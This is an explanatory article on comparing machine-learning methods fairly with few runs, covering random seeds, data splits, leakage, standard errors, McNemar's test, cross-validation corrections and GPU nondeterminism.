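# Fair comparison of learning methods in small experiments: data splits, random seeds, budgets and significance tests

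## What is being compared, and why one run does not settle it

Much of machine-learning research consists of experiments that compare a new learning method with an existing one, called the baseline. Researchers train models with both methods, score them on unseen data, and report the difference. A learning method is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model, including the architecture, the optimiser and the tuning, which is the search for good settings such as the learning rate. A model is one product of that procedure.

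Most such methods rely on chance. Training starts from random initial weights and visits the examples in a random order. The seed, a number that starts the random number generator, determines both. A run is one complete training of one method, ending in one score. Changing the seed usually changes the score, and so does changing the split, which is the division of the data into parts for training, for tuning (validation) and for the final score (test). Averaging over a thousand runs of each method would remove most of this variation, but a run may take hours or weeks of computing, so researchers often have to compare methods using only two or three runs of each.

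### Ten scores

Suppose a researcher has a baseline, A, a new method, B, and enough computing time for ten runs. The researcher draws five splits of one data set, picks a seed for each, and trains both methods on each split with that split's seed. The scores, made up for illustration, are the percentages of test cases that the model classified correctly.

| Split and seed | Baseline A | New method B |
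|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
| 3 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| 4 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Mean | 72.2 | 73.3 |

On average B leads by 1.1 points, but with only one run of each method, either could have come out ahead. A's best run, at 74.4, beats three of B's five. Of the 25 ways to pick one run from each column, 7 put A ahead, and the apparent effect of switching to B ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 4.8. A researcher who copies the baseline's score from an earlier paper is doing much the same as picking runs from different rows, since the earlier run had its own seed and perhaps its own split.

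### One score is one draw

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a benchmark score as one random draw from the distribution of scores that the method would produce over unlimited runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan notes that for most of the benchmark's history, the two leading methods have differed by less than one point.

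The usual measure of such spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the mean. A's five scores differ from their mean of 72.2 by −1.0, 0.8, −2.1, 2.2 and 0.1 points. The squares of these differences add up to 10.9. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 2.725, whose square root is 1.65 points. The same calculation for B gives 1.59 points. These spreads are wide for image classification. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) found standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 points across nine pairings of network and data set, with 50 runs of each.

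Other kinds of training vary far more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek. When their benchmark score did not improve, they spent several weeks building new training corpora before they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Three seeds gave scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

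The results of repeated runs also need not be spread evenly around the mean. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined a public collection of 1,000 runs of one small image network. One run in ten fell about 2 points or more below the median, and the worst fell 8 points below. If a baseline's result comes from one of these low runs, almost any competing method will look better than it should.

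Jordan tested whether some seeds yield better models by dividing the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and checking whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. After full training, they hardly did. The best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so their advantage was almost entirely specific to the first 5,000 images. The bad Greek run, by contrast, did produce a worse model, which failed to give the requested answer line on 41 per cent of items, against 10 and 3 per cent for the other two runs. Jordan also found real differences in quality between runs where training was unstable, as in fine-tuning the larger version of the language model BERT. A high score may therefore reflect a better model or only a test set that happens to suit it, and neither shows that the method is better.

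### Three questions that need different experiments

How much a lucky run matters depends on what the researcher is choosing between. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) distinguishes nine statistical questions in the field by whether a study covers one task or several, evaluates trained classifiers or the algorithms that produce them, estimates accuracy or chooses between alternatives, and has much data or little. In *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, Williams (2026) reduces the choices between alternatives to three: which of two trained models is better, which learning method is better on one task, and which learning method is better across tasks.

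Dietterich's example of a choice between models is a company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company will put the same finished classifier into every instrument and never retrain it. To choose between two candidates, it needs to test both on a large set of freshly labelled cells. More cells would make the comparison more precise, but further training runs would not help, because they would produce different models.

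A company that sells an email program may need to choose between two learning methods for its junk filter. The program retrains the filter on the messages each customer flags, so the company ships the method and never sees the data that the customers' models are trained on. Its experiment therefore has to train each method repeatedly, ideally on separate training sets. Testing one model from each method on a million messages would show very precisely which of those two models was better, but not which method would generally produce better filters for customers.

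Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often researchers would reach a false conclusion about two methods by comparing one trained model from each. They took seven language tasks, such as finding the names in a sentence, and trained the same network 100,000 times on each. They assigned half of the models to "approach A" and half to a fictitious rival, then compared models from the two halves with a standard significance test on the test set. Because the methods were identical, only about 5 per cent of the comparisons should have come out significant at the threshold used, but 11 to 34 per cent did, depending on the task. Reimers and Gurevych do not blame the test, which checks whether two particular models differ, as models from different seeds often do. The mistake is to attribute that difference to the method,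 when both models were trained by the same one.

Most research papers aim even more broadly, for a method that works well on tasks in general. For that purpose, each task counts as one observation, however many runs it receives. Williams gives an example in which a graph neural network and a large language model each had to tell natural sentences mixing two languages from altered copies, across eleven language pairs. The language model was clearly better on Turkish and English, but the graph network won on four of the eleven pairs. Williams's analysis gave a 74 per cent probability that the two would be practically equal on a new pair, which is too low to settle the matter. A test on Turkish and English alone would have given a firm answer for that pair but a misleading one for language pairs in general.

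### What the experiment estimates

The ten scores concern the choice between methods on one task. The quantity that the researcher wants is the difference in expected score,

Δ = μ(B) − μ(A),

where μ is the average that a method would reach over endless repetitions. The definition is incomplete until it states what changes from one repetition to the next. For Huang it is the randomness of training, with the model and recipe held constant. Dietterich averages over fresh training sets of a given size and over every case in the population. Bouthillier and colleagues average over new splits of the data at hand, over seeds, and over the luck of the tuning as well. These are different quantities, and B could lead on one and trail on another.

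In experimental design, as Williams explains, a fixed factor is one whose particular values interest the experimenter. A random factor takes values from a large pool, and the experimenter wants to generalise to values that did not come up. In the table, the method is a fixed factor with two values, A and B. Split and seed are random factors, because no particular split or seed matters in itself. The test cases are also a random factor, although each score already averages over them. Williams assumes that someone has already optimised the settings, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues count the search for settings among the random factors. They found that chance in this search changed scores about as much as the initial weights did. If tuning is part of the method, their view is the more consistent one.

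Whether a factor is fixed or random can depend on the claim. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent to find a ball in small grid worlds and scored every run on the same 64 maps. Some maps are harder than others for every agent. This difficulty affects both kinds of agent equally, so it cancels when they are compared on those 64 maps. A claim about how well an agent does on new maps has additional uncertainty because the 64 maps were drawn by chance, and only using more maps will reduce it.

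Knopov and Shvai draw the corresponding distinction for test sets, between a difference on one test set and a difference over the population behind it. If method B happens to suit the items in a shared test set, every run of B has the same advantage. Adding runs does not shrink this advantage, and the spread between runs does not reveal it. Resampling the test items gives an idea of its size. Whether the benchmark resembles the intended use is a separate question, which only other benchmarks can help answer.

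A careful study therefore states which sources of variation its error bars leave out. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) repeated seven training set-ups with four seeds each, and warns that its intervals describe variation among those four runs and do not cover new photographs or new splits. The split and seed change together across the five rows of the table, so the rows most naturally estimate the difference over new seeds and new splits of this one data set.

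### How far to trust a mean of five

The mean of five runs estimates each method's expected score, and the standard error measures how much that estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 1.65/√5 = 0.74 points for A and 1.59/√5 = 0.71 for B. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* checks the formula on 36 blood-sugar readings with a standard deviation of 30. The formula gives 30/√36 = 5, and 10,000 simulated repetitions give 5.01. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

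Papers often report a mean with a ± sign without specifying whether the number after it is the standard deviation or the standard error. For A, 72.2 ± 1.65 and 72.2 ± 0.74 are both correct. The first gives the standard deviation across single runs, and the second gives the standard error of the mean. Under the author checklist reprinted in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), authors should state which one they report and which sources of variation it captures.

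A significance test assumes that the methods do not differ, which is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose that in another experiment the new method wins seven of eight matched pairs of runs. If the methods did not differ, each pair would be like a fair coin toss. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, 9 contain seven or more wins for the new method and another 9 contain seven or more losses, so p = 18/256, or 0.07. Reading this as a 7 per cent probability that the methods are equal is a mistake, and Williams quotes the American Statistical Association's warning against it. The p-value also does not measure the size of the difference, because with enough data even a trivial difference yields a tiny p-value.

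By convention, many researchers declare a difference between methods when p falls below 0.05. Declaring a difference when none exists is a false positive. At that threshold, a test that works as intended gives a false positive in about one of every twenty comparisons of identical methods. At the worst rate Reimers and Gurevych observed, there would be about seven false positives in twenty comparisons.

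Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. In the coin example, seven wins out of eight did not pass the threshold, so the new method must win all eight. If it truly wins 80 per cent of pairs, the probability of that is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The experiment would therefore miss a large, real advantage about five times out of six, and a report of "no significant difference" would mean very little. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that 90 per cent power would have required about 11 runs per recipe to detect an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

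B's mean is 1.1 points higher, which is about one and a half times the standard error of either mean. The columns overlap heavily when treated as two separate sets of five results, but B is ahead in every row. Comparing the columns as separate sets requires a different test from comparing them row by row, and until the researcher has justified one of these comparisons, the table does not establish whether B is the better method.

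## Data splits: giving every method the same data

We can compare A and B row by row only because both methods used the same five splits. Both scored lowest on split 3, and both scored more than three points higher on split 4. If the researcher had drawn a new split for every run, one method could have looked better just because it got easier splits. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the draw of the data caused more variation than any other source they measured.

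The remedy is to draw the splits before any training and store them as lists of case numbers, one list each for training, validation and testing. Every method, including the baseline, then uses the same lists, which usually means rerunning the baseline. Storing only the splitting program's seed is riskier, because a software update or a re-sorted file can make the same seed produce a different split.

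The researcher tunes on the validation data only and scores the test cases once, after making every choice. Each earlier look at the test scores lets the researcher keep choices that happen to suit those cases, and the new method usually gets more of these looks than the baseline. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists overfitting through repeated use of the same evaluation data as a known fault in the field. It mentions one safeguard, which is to keep separate sets for tuning and development, so that the researcher doesn't choose a model's settings on the same cases that guide the project's daily work.

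When one data set is split several times, a test case in one split is often a training case in another. The researcher therefore has to choose the tuning procedure before seeing any test score, and run it separately within each split.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases enters training. It can happen before the split, for example when a researcher uses the labels of the whole data set to select the most informative measurements. It can also happen through the split, when the training data contains near-copies of test cases, such as another frame of the same video or another scan of the same patient. The comparison is then unfair even if every method uses the same splits, because some methods gain more from near-copies than others.

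Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images have near-copies in the training data, and that two methods each classify 85 per cent of new images correctly. One method memorises its training images and gets all 100 copies right, while the other does no better on copies than on new images. The first method then scores 86.5 per cent and the second 85 per cent. The first method would have no such lead on new images, but the 1.5-point difference would reappear with every seed and, if the copies are scattered through the data, on every random split.

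Text has a milder version of the problem, because sentences from one article share names and vocabulary. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, describe a collection of newspaper text in which the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and only once in the test set. Splitting the sentences at random would probably have put parts of that article in both the training and test sets. They suggest that such overlap is why the programs they tested scored slightly higher on random splits than on a split that kept articles together.

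To guard against leakage between training and test data, researchers usually split by group, so that all copies of an image, all scans of a patient or all sentences of an article fall in the same set. If users will apply the model to future data, the researcher can train on older cases and test on newer ones.

### How noisy a test set is

Even without leakage, a test set is only a sample of the cases that matter. If a model has a true accuracy of p, each test case is like a toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability p. The number of correct answers among n independent cases then follows the binomial distribution, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is

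√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 90 per cent accuracy on 1,000 test cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. About 19 in 20 such test sets would give a score within 1.9 points of the true accuracy. With 10,000 cases the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and with 200 it rises to 2.1. If the cases come in groups, such as sentences from the same article, the uncertainty is usually larger than this formula gives.

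At A's accuracy of 72.2 per cent, a score measured on 1,000 test cases would have a standard error of 1.4 points. A's five scores have a standard deviation of 1.65 points, so if the test sets were of that size, most of the spread could come from which cases were in each test set.

### McNemar's test

Two models tested on the same cases share much of this noise, because a case that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. McNemar's test uses this by counting only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The invented counts below show two situations in which A's model classifies 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and B's model 920.

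| Test cases | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 875 | 840 |
| Only A's model right | 25 | 60 |
| Only B's model right | 45 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 55 | 20 |

If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss between them. The test statistic is

(|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b),

where a and b are the numbers of cases that only A's model and only B's model got right. Values above 3.84 correspond to p below 0.05. When the models mostly agree, the statistic is 19²/70 = 5.2 and p is about 0.02. When they often disagree, it is 19²/140 = 2.6 and p is about 0.11. The lead is 20 cases either way, but a 45 to 25 result is less likely to arise by chance than 80 to 60. A test that treated the two accuracies as independent samples would miss this distinction, and Dietterich sees no justification for ever using one.

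A small p-value from McNemar's test is evidence that two trained models differ. It is much weaker evidence that the methods differ, as the false positives Reimers and Gurevych reported show, because the test doesn't measure how much the result would change with another training run.

Yet Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for methods that a researcher can run only once, and in his experiments its false-positive rate never exceeded the target. The difference probably comes from the experimental setup. Dietterich used small data sets, where the random choice of test cases can easily affect the results more than randomness in training does. He also compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the class of the most similar training case and needs no random initial weights.

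### One standard split or many random ones

Many benchmarks come with a standard split that everyone uses. It lets researchers compare their results with published ones and requires only one training run per method. A split that follows the order of publication also tends to keep each article within one part of the split. The disadvantage of a standard split is that a whole field selects its methods using a single sample of test cases.

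Gorman and Bedrick checked whether rankings on a standard split hold on other splits. They collected nine part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Each had been reported as the best of its time on the same split of *Wall Street Journal* text. Six of the nine still ran, and on the standard split they ranked in the published order. All differences were significant by McNemar's test, including the Stanford tagger's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS.

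They then retrained the six taggers on twenty random splits, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the repeated testing. The Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS on only one split, and it was worse on two. On a re-annotated portion of the same text, it was never significantly better, and it was worse on fourteen splits. The stricter threshold may explain some of the missing significance, but not why the Stanford tagger did worse on fourteen splits. Most of the ranking held up, since the other four pairs of neighbouring taggers differed significantly on at least 19 of the 20 splits of the original text.

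The effect of the split also depends on the method. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) retrained three named-entity recognition (NER) libraries on ten random splits. Scores varied across the splits by 1 to 1.5 per cent for two of the libraries and by 4.2 per cent for the third.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, reply that random splits are misleading too, because they make the test data resemble the training data more closely than new data would. For seven language tasks, they compared results on random splits with results on new samples of the kind of text users would expect a system to handle, such as news from another agency or later tweets. Results were better on the random splits for all seven tasks. On random splits, a classifier for spotting swapped words made about 80 per cent fewer errors than random guessing,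 but only 45 per cent fewer on sentences from a different collection of books.

The ranking of methods can change as well. On random splits, a part-of-speech tagger with an extra output layer eliminated 96.2 per cent of the errors that guessing would make, compared with 95.2 per cent without the layer. On text from another news agency, it eliminated 92.7 per cent with the layer and 93.0 per cent without it. Leakage would produce this kind of reversal, because the more elaborate method would benefit from the test data's similarity to the training data, which new data lack. But this is a single example, and the evidence that random splits inflate scores is much stronger than the evidence that they rank methods wrongly.

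Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets. Where none exist, they recommend deliberately biased splits, such as testing on the longest sentences or on a cluster of examples unlike the rest. The cluster splits predicted performance on new samples best, though they were still too optimistic in four of the seven tasks. Biased splits also give researchers more choices, and a researcher who picks the split after seeing the results can make almost any method look good or bad. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library with 31 ways to split a data set, reports that one classifier scored 98 per cent on a random split of a toy problem and between 59 and 91 per cent on five adversarial splits.

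The two papers disagree partly because they estimate different quantities. Gorman and Bedrick ask which method is better on new samples from one body of text, and repeated random splits suit that question. Søgaard and colleagues are concerned with text from outside it, which re-splitting the original data cannot fully represent. A researcher with one data set can answer only the first question and should limit any claim to text from the same source.

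Out-of-bootstrap splits are another way to draw random splits, and Bouthillier and colleagues used them to imitate the collection of new data sets. From n cases, the researcher draws n at random with replacement to form the training set, so some cases enter it several times and others never. Each case has a probability of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of being left out, or about 37 per cent when n is large. The test set comes from these left-out cases, and the validation set should too, because if it is taken from the resampled training data, exact copies of some cases will be in both the training and validation sets.

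### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small data set. The researcher divides the data into k equal parts, called folds, and trains each method k times, each time leaving out a different fold and testing on it. Ten folds give ten differences in score between methods A and B. These differences are not independent of each other, but an ordinary paired t-test, which compares the mean difference with its standard error, assumes that they are.

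The ten scores from ten-fold cross-validation are not independent, because any two of the training sets share eight of their nine folds. Each test fold also serves as training data for the other nine runs. Dietterich gives an example with two folds, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a data set that contains a small cluster of one class, in which the two scores tend to rise and fall together. If the whole cluster falls into one fold, both scores suffer. The classifier misses the cluster when trained on the other fold, and can misclassify nearby cases when trained on the fold that contains the cluster. If the cluster divides evenly between the folds, both scores improve.

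The effect on the standard error follows from a short calculation. Suppose that J splits each give a difference with variance σ², and that any two of these differences have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

Adding splits shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched. The researcher does not know σ² and has to estimate it from S², the sample variance of the J differences. On average S² equals only σ²(1 − ρ), because variation that moves all the differences together does not show in the spread between them. Substituting S²/(1 − ρ) for σ² gives the variance of the mean as

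S²[1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)].

The ordinary t-test uses S²/J, which leaves out the second term. The scores are not enough to estimate that term, because they provide only a mean and a variance, and there are three unknowns: the true difference, σ² and ρ.

In 1999 Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple stand-in for ρ. They assume that the result on a test case depends on the case and on the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. Two random splits are then correlated only through the test cases they share. With n₁ training cases and n₂ test cases, ρ becomes n₂/(n₁ + n₂), the fraction of the data in the test set, and ρ/(1 − ρ) simplifies to n₂/n₁. The corrected variance of the mean is

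S²(1/J + n₂/n₁).

In ten-fold cross-validation, the test set is one ninth the size of the training set, so the correction multiplies S² by 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 instead of 1/10. This increases the standard error by a factor of about 1.45. If the researcher repeats the ten folds 30 times, dividing the data anew each time, the ordinary formula divides S² by 300, and the correction multiplies the standard error by almost 6.

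The correction also matters for the ten scores. The differences between B and A in the five rows are 0.6, 1.9, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.64. The ordinary standard error of their mean is 0.64/√5 = 0.29 points. If each split used four fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing, the correction replaces the factor 1/5 in the squared standard error with 1/5 + 1/4, which raises the standard error to 0.43 points.

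Nadeau and Bengio derived the formula for repeated random splits, whose test sets overlap. It is only a rule of thumb for cross-validation, because the test folds within one round do not overlap. The test still gives too many false positives if the true correlation is higher than assumed, and it loses power if the correlation is lower. In their simulations on sets of 300 letter images, the corrected test's false-positive rate was usually close to or slightly below the intended rate. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

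### The 5×2 test

Dietterich's solution is to reduce the overlap. In the 5×2 test, the researcher divides the data into random halves, trains both methods on each half and tests them on the other. This gives two differences, from which the researcher computes a variance, s². After five such divisions, the test statistic is

t = d/√((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5),

where d is the first difference from the first division. The researcher compares t with the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, for which p falls below 0.05 when t is above 2.57 or below −2.57.

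Dietterich chose halves so that the two training sets of a division would have no case in common. He used a single difference in the numerator because the mean over all the folds was sometimes badly off in early trials, which had produced many of the false positives. Every model trains on only half the data, and each method needs ten runs, twice as many as A and B received. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, found that the test's result could change with details that should not matter. Alpaydin's version combines several statistics instead of relying on one difference, and it had fewer false positives and more power in simulations.

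### How often cross-validation tests mislead

Researchers have known since the 1990s that folds are dependent, but most applied work ignores this. In a May 2026 preprint, *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues searched five years of papers in high-impact journals and found 210 studies that compared models with a clearly described test on cross-validation results. Of these, 204 used a test that assumes independent folds. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter policies or among studies that shared their code.

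Zeng and colleagues measured the consequences using comparisons in which neither side was truly better. They drew a sample from a larger data set, made two copies and shuffled the labels of the same percentage of cases in each, choosing the cases independently for each copy. Then they trained the same algorithm on both copies with identical folds. The two sets of models differed, but their expected accuracy was the same, so every significant result was a false positive. They did this for handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways, varying the sample size, the amount of shuffling and the tuning method across 420 scenarios, most with 100 repetitions.

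At a threshold of 5 per cent, the paired t-test on one round of ten-fold cross-validation gave about 19 per cent false positives on average. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times, which many guides recommend for stability, raised the rate to 77 per cent. In any finite sample, one of two equally good methods will happen to do slightly better. Repeating the cross-validation measures that chance difference more precisely, and the t-test treats the added precision as evidence about the population. Entering individual test cases instead of fold averages raised the rate further, from 24 to 38 per cent for a single round on the metabolic data.

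The 5×2 test kept its false-positive rate to the 5 per cent level. The corrected t-test's rate was clearly above 5 per cent in 19 per cent of the scenarios with five folds and 44 per cent of those with ten, but not in a second set of simulations with a different design. Zeng and colleagues stress that their survey does not show that the 204 studies' findings are false, since a large difference can remain significant under a valid test.

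The choice of cross-validation set-up and significance test can also affect whether a difference between methods appears significant. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, compared five common classifiers on brain scans, using 25 cross-validation set-ups and four significance tests. In the largest data set, no pair of classifiers differed significantly under all 100 combinations, but nearly every pair did under at least one. The plan that the researcher fixes before training should therefore include the number of folds, the number of repetitions and the test, along with the splits.

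Zeng and colleagues recommend their new test, SHARP, which repeatedly divides the data into two halves and runs a separate cross-validation within each. The halves share no cases, so their two results are independent, which lets the test estimate both σ² and ρ instead of assuming a value. SHARP kept false positives near 5 per cent and detected real differences more often than the 5×2 test, by 28 percentage points on average. But the version that performed best trains each method 600 times, on less than half the data each time. The corrected t-test is more practical for researchers who can do only a handful of runs, because it needs no runs beyond those they already have.

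## Random seeds: what to vary and what counts as an independent run

Once the splits are fixed, every run still needs a seed. The generator that it starts produces a long sequence of random-looking numbers, and training draws on this sequence for several purposes:

- the initial weights of the network
- the order in which training visits the examples
- data augmentation, which makes random changes to the examples, such as flipping or cropping an image
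- dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step
- the environment, if an agent learns by trial and error in a simulated world with random starting positions or maps.

When a single seed controls all of these, two different methods can get different random numbers from the same seed. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, tested small changes to a language model with 163 million parameters. One change added weights, so the program drew more random numbers before training began, which shifted every later draw. As a result, the two versions differed in their dropout and in the initial values of the weights they had in common, even though they started from the same seed.

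Giving each purpose its own generator and seed is safer. If the software has only one generator, the researcher can seed it before creating the weights and again before training, as Thomas did to separate the two.

The seed also has to reach every part of the program. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that take images as input, reports standard deviations over three seeds but discloses that the seed never reached the code that shuffles the training data, so all three runs used the examples in the same order. Adding one line to seed every generator just before training would have fixed this. Printing the numbers of the first few examples in each run is enough to reveal such a fault. For every source of randomness, Bouthillier and colleagues trained five times with each of five seeds. They also interrupted and resumed training after each pass through the data.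 These checks uncovered many bugs.

### What stays random when every seed is fixed

Two runs with identical seeds can still end differently on a GPU, the type of processor that does most neural network training. The GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can make the order change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

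A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their partial results can vary from one run to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists another cause: some software picks automatically among several algorithms and may not pick the same one each time. Different GPU models also divide the work differently, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains, so moving a program to another machine can change its results.

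Training amplifies these tiny rounding differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then repeated the run after changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by 10.4 points after three. The finished models scored 90.0 and 90.12 per cent. Across 100 runs, such one-bit changes produced roughly as much spread as new initial weights did.

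Rounding on the GPU has a similar effect. When Summers and Dinneen fixed every seed and let only the rounding vary, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, compared with 0.26 when everything varied. In an earlier experiment on similar networks, Morin and Willetts found that the standard deviation with fixed seeds was 74 per cent of that with different seeds (*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, 2020).

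No seed controls this noise, but many programs have a slower deterministic mode that removes it. The slowdown was about 15 per cent for Summers and Dinneen. For the small network in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. Some programs are repeatable without this mode. Thomas reran a training of more than three hours on another machine over a month later, and the two models were bit-for-bit identical. Bouthillier and colleagues had to fix the GPU model, the driver and the software version, and one of their five tasks was still not fully repeatable.

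Repeatability helps a researcher find bugs and study one source of randomness at a time, but it does not make a comparison more reliable, because a run that repeats exactly is still one draw from the distribution of scores. Averaging scores over several seeds also averages over the variation caused by rounding.

### How much each source matters

Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of randomness separately on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, outlining objects in photographs, judging whether film reviews are positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only that source's seed. They also ran 20 independent searches for good settings with each tuning method, of up to 200 trials each.

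Drawing new data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. For the three classification tasks, the spread from new data was close to what the binomial formula predicts for a test set of that size. Much of the data's effect therefore comes from which cases happen to be in the test set, and it should be smaller on benchmarks with larger test sets.

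The variation from each source of randomness does not add up to the total. Summers and Dinneen measured a standard deviation of 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for GPU rounding. If these were separate contributions, their variances would add and the total standard deviation would be 0.47, but the measured total was 0.26. Any small disturbance changes the course of training, and a second disturbance adds little further variation.

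Language models show the same pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The loss, the error measure that training minimises, had a standard deviation of 0.0076 with new initial weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. Thomas concluded instead that initial weights matter most, based on standard deviations of 0.012 for the weights and 0.009 for the rest of training. But each of these two figures comes from only three runs, and two equally strong sources of variation would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in three.

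Thomas shows how large the noise from seeds can be. Changing only the seed lowered the loss by 0.018 in one run and by 0.038 in another. Three of the six changes to the method that had seemed to help had lowered it by only 0.013 to 0.023.

Drawing new data may add less variation, relative to other sources, when language models train on very large text collections. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) drew different random selections of training text for models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. The standard deviation across selections was at most 0.56 points, similar to that from the training seed. However, the experiment used the same tests for every model, so it left out variation from the choice of test set, which was a large part of the variation Bouthillier and colleagues had measured.

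How stable language models appear also depends on what the researcher measures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped during training. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed.

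Averaging over many tasks hides some of the variation between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra training stage with three seeds. The average gain over a group of tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported that the stage helps or harms grammar, depending on the seed.

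### Why varying more sources improves the estimate

Keeping as much as possible constant across runs reduces the spread between their scores, but it can make their mean less accurate. Suppose the choice of split contributes a variance of 3 to each score and the seed contributes 1, in squared percentage points. If a researcher trains five times on one split, with a different seed each time, the scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point. But the split affects all five scores, so the variance of their mean is 3 + 1/5 = 3.2, and the true standard error is 1.8 points. If each run also uses a new split, the standard deviation of the scores rises to 2 points, but the variance of the mean falls to 4/5 and the standard error to 0.9 points.

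The researcher with one split would also not notice the problem, because the usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation divided by √5, gives 0.45 points, a quarter of the true value.

The algebra for overlapping splits applies here too, with a shared choice in place of shared data. Let v be the variance of a single score and ρ the correlation between runs, which here is the share of v that comes from choices the runs have in common. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean of k runs as

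v/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρv.

When the correlation ρ between runs is above zero, k runs are equivalent to only k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent runs. At ρ = 0.5, five runs are equivalent to 1.7 independent runs, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many runs the researcher adds.

Bouthillier and colleagues tuned once, kept the resulting settings, and averaged up to 100 runs. They repeated this 20 times per task to see how much the average changed. When only the initial weights varied, which they describe as the most common practice, the average of many runs was at best as precise as the average of two fully independent runs. When each run used new data, it was as precise as the average of 2 to 10 independent runs, depending on the task. When everything except the tuning varied, the range was 2 to 100.

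Repeating the tuning for every run would be better still, but it often takes too much compute. With k runs and a search of T trials, it requires about kT trainings instead of k + T. In one set of experiments, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with separate tuning and 21 hours with shared tuning. Varying the other sources of variation takes no extra compute, since every run needs a split, initial weights and a data order anyway.

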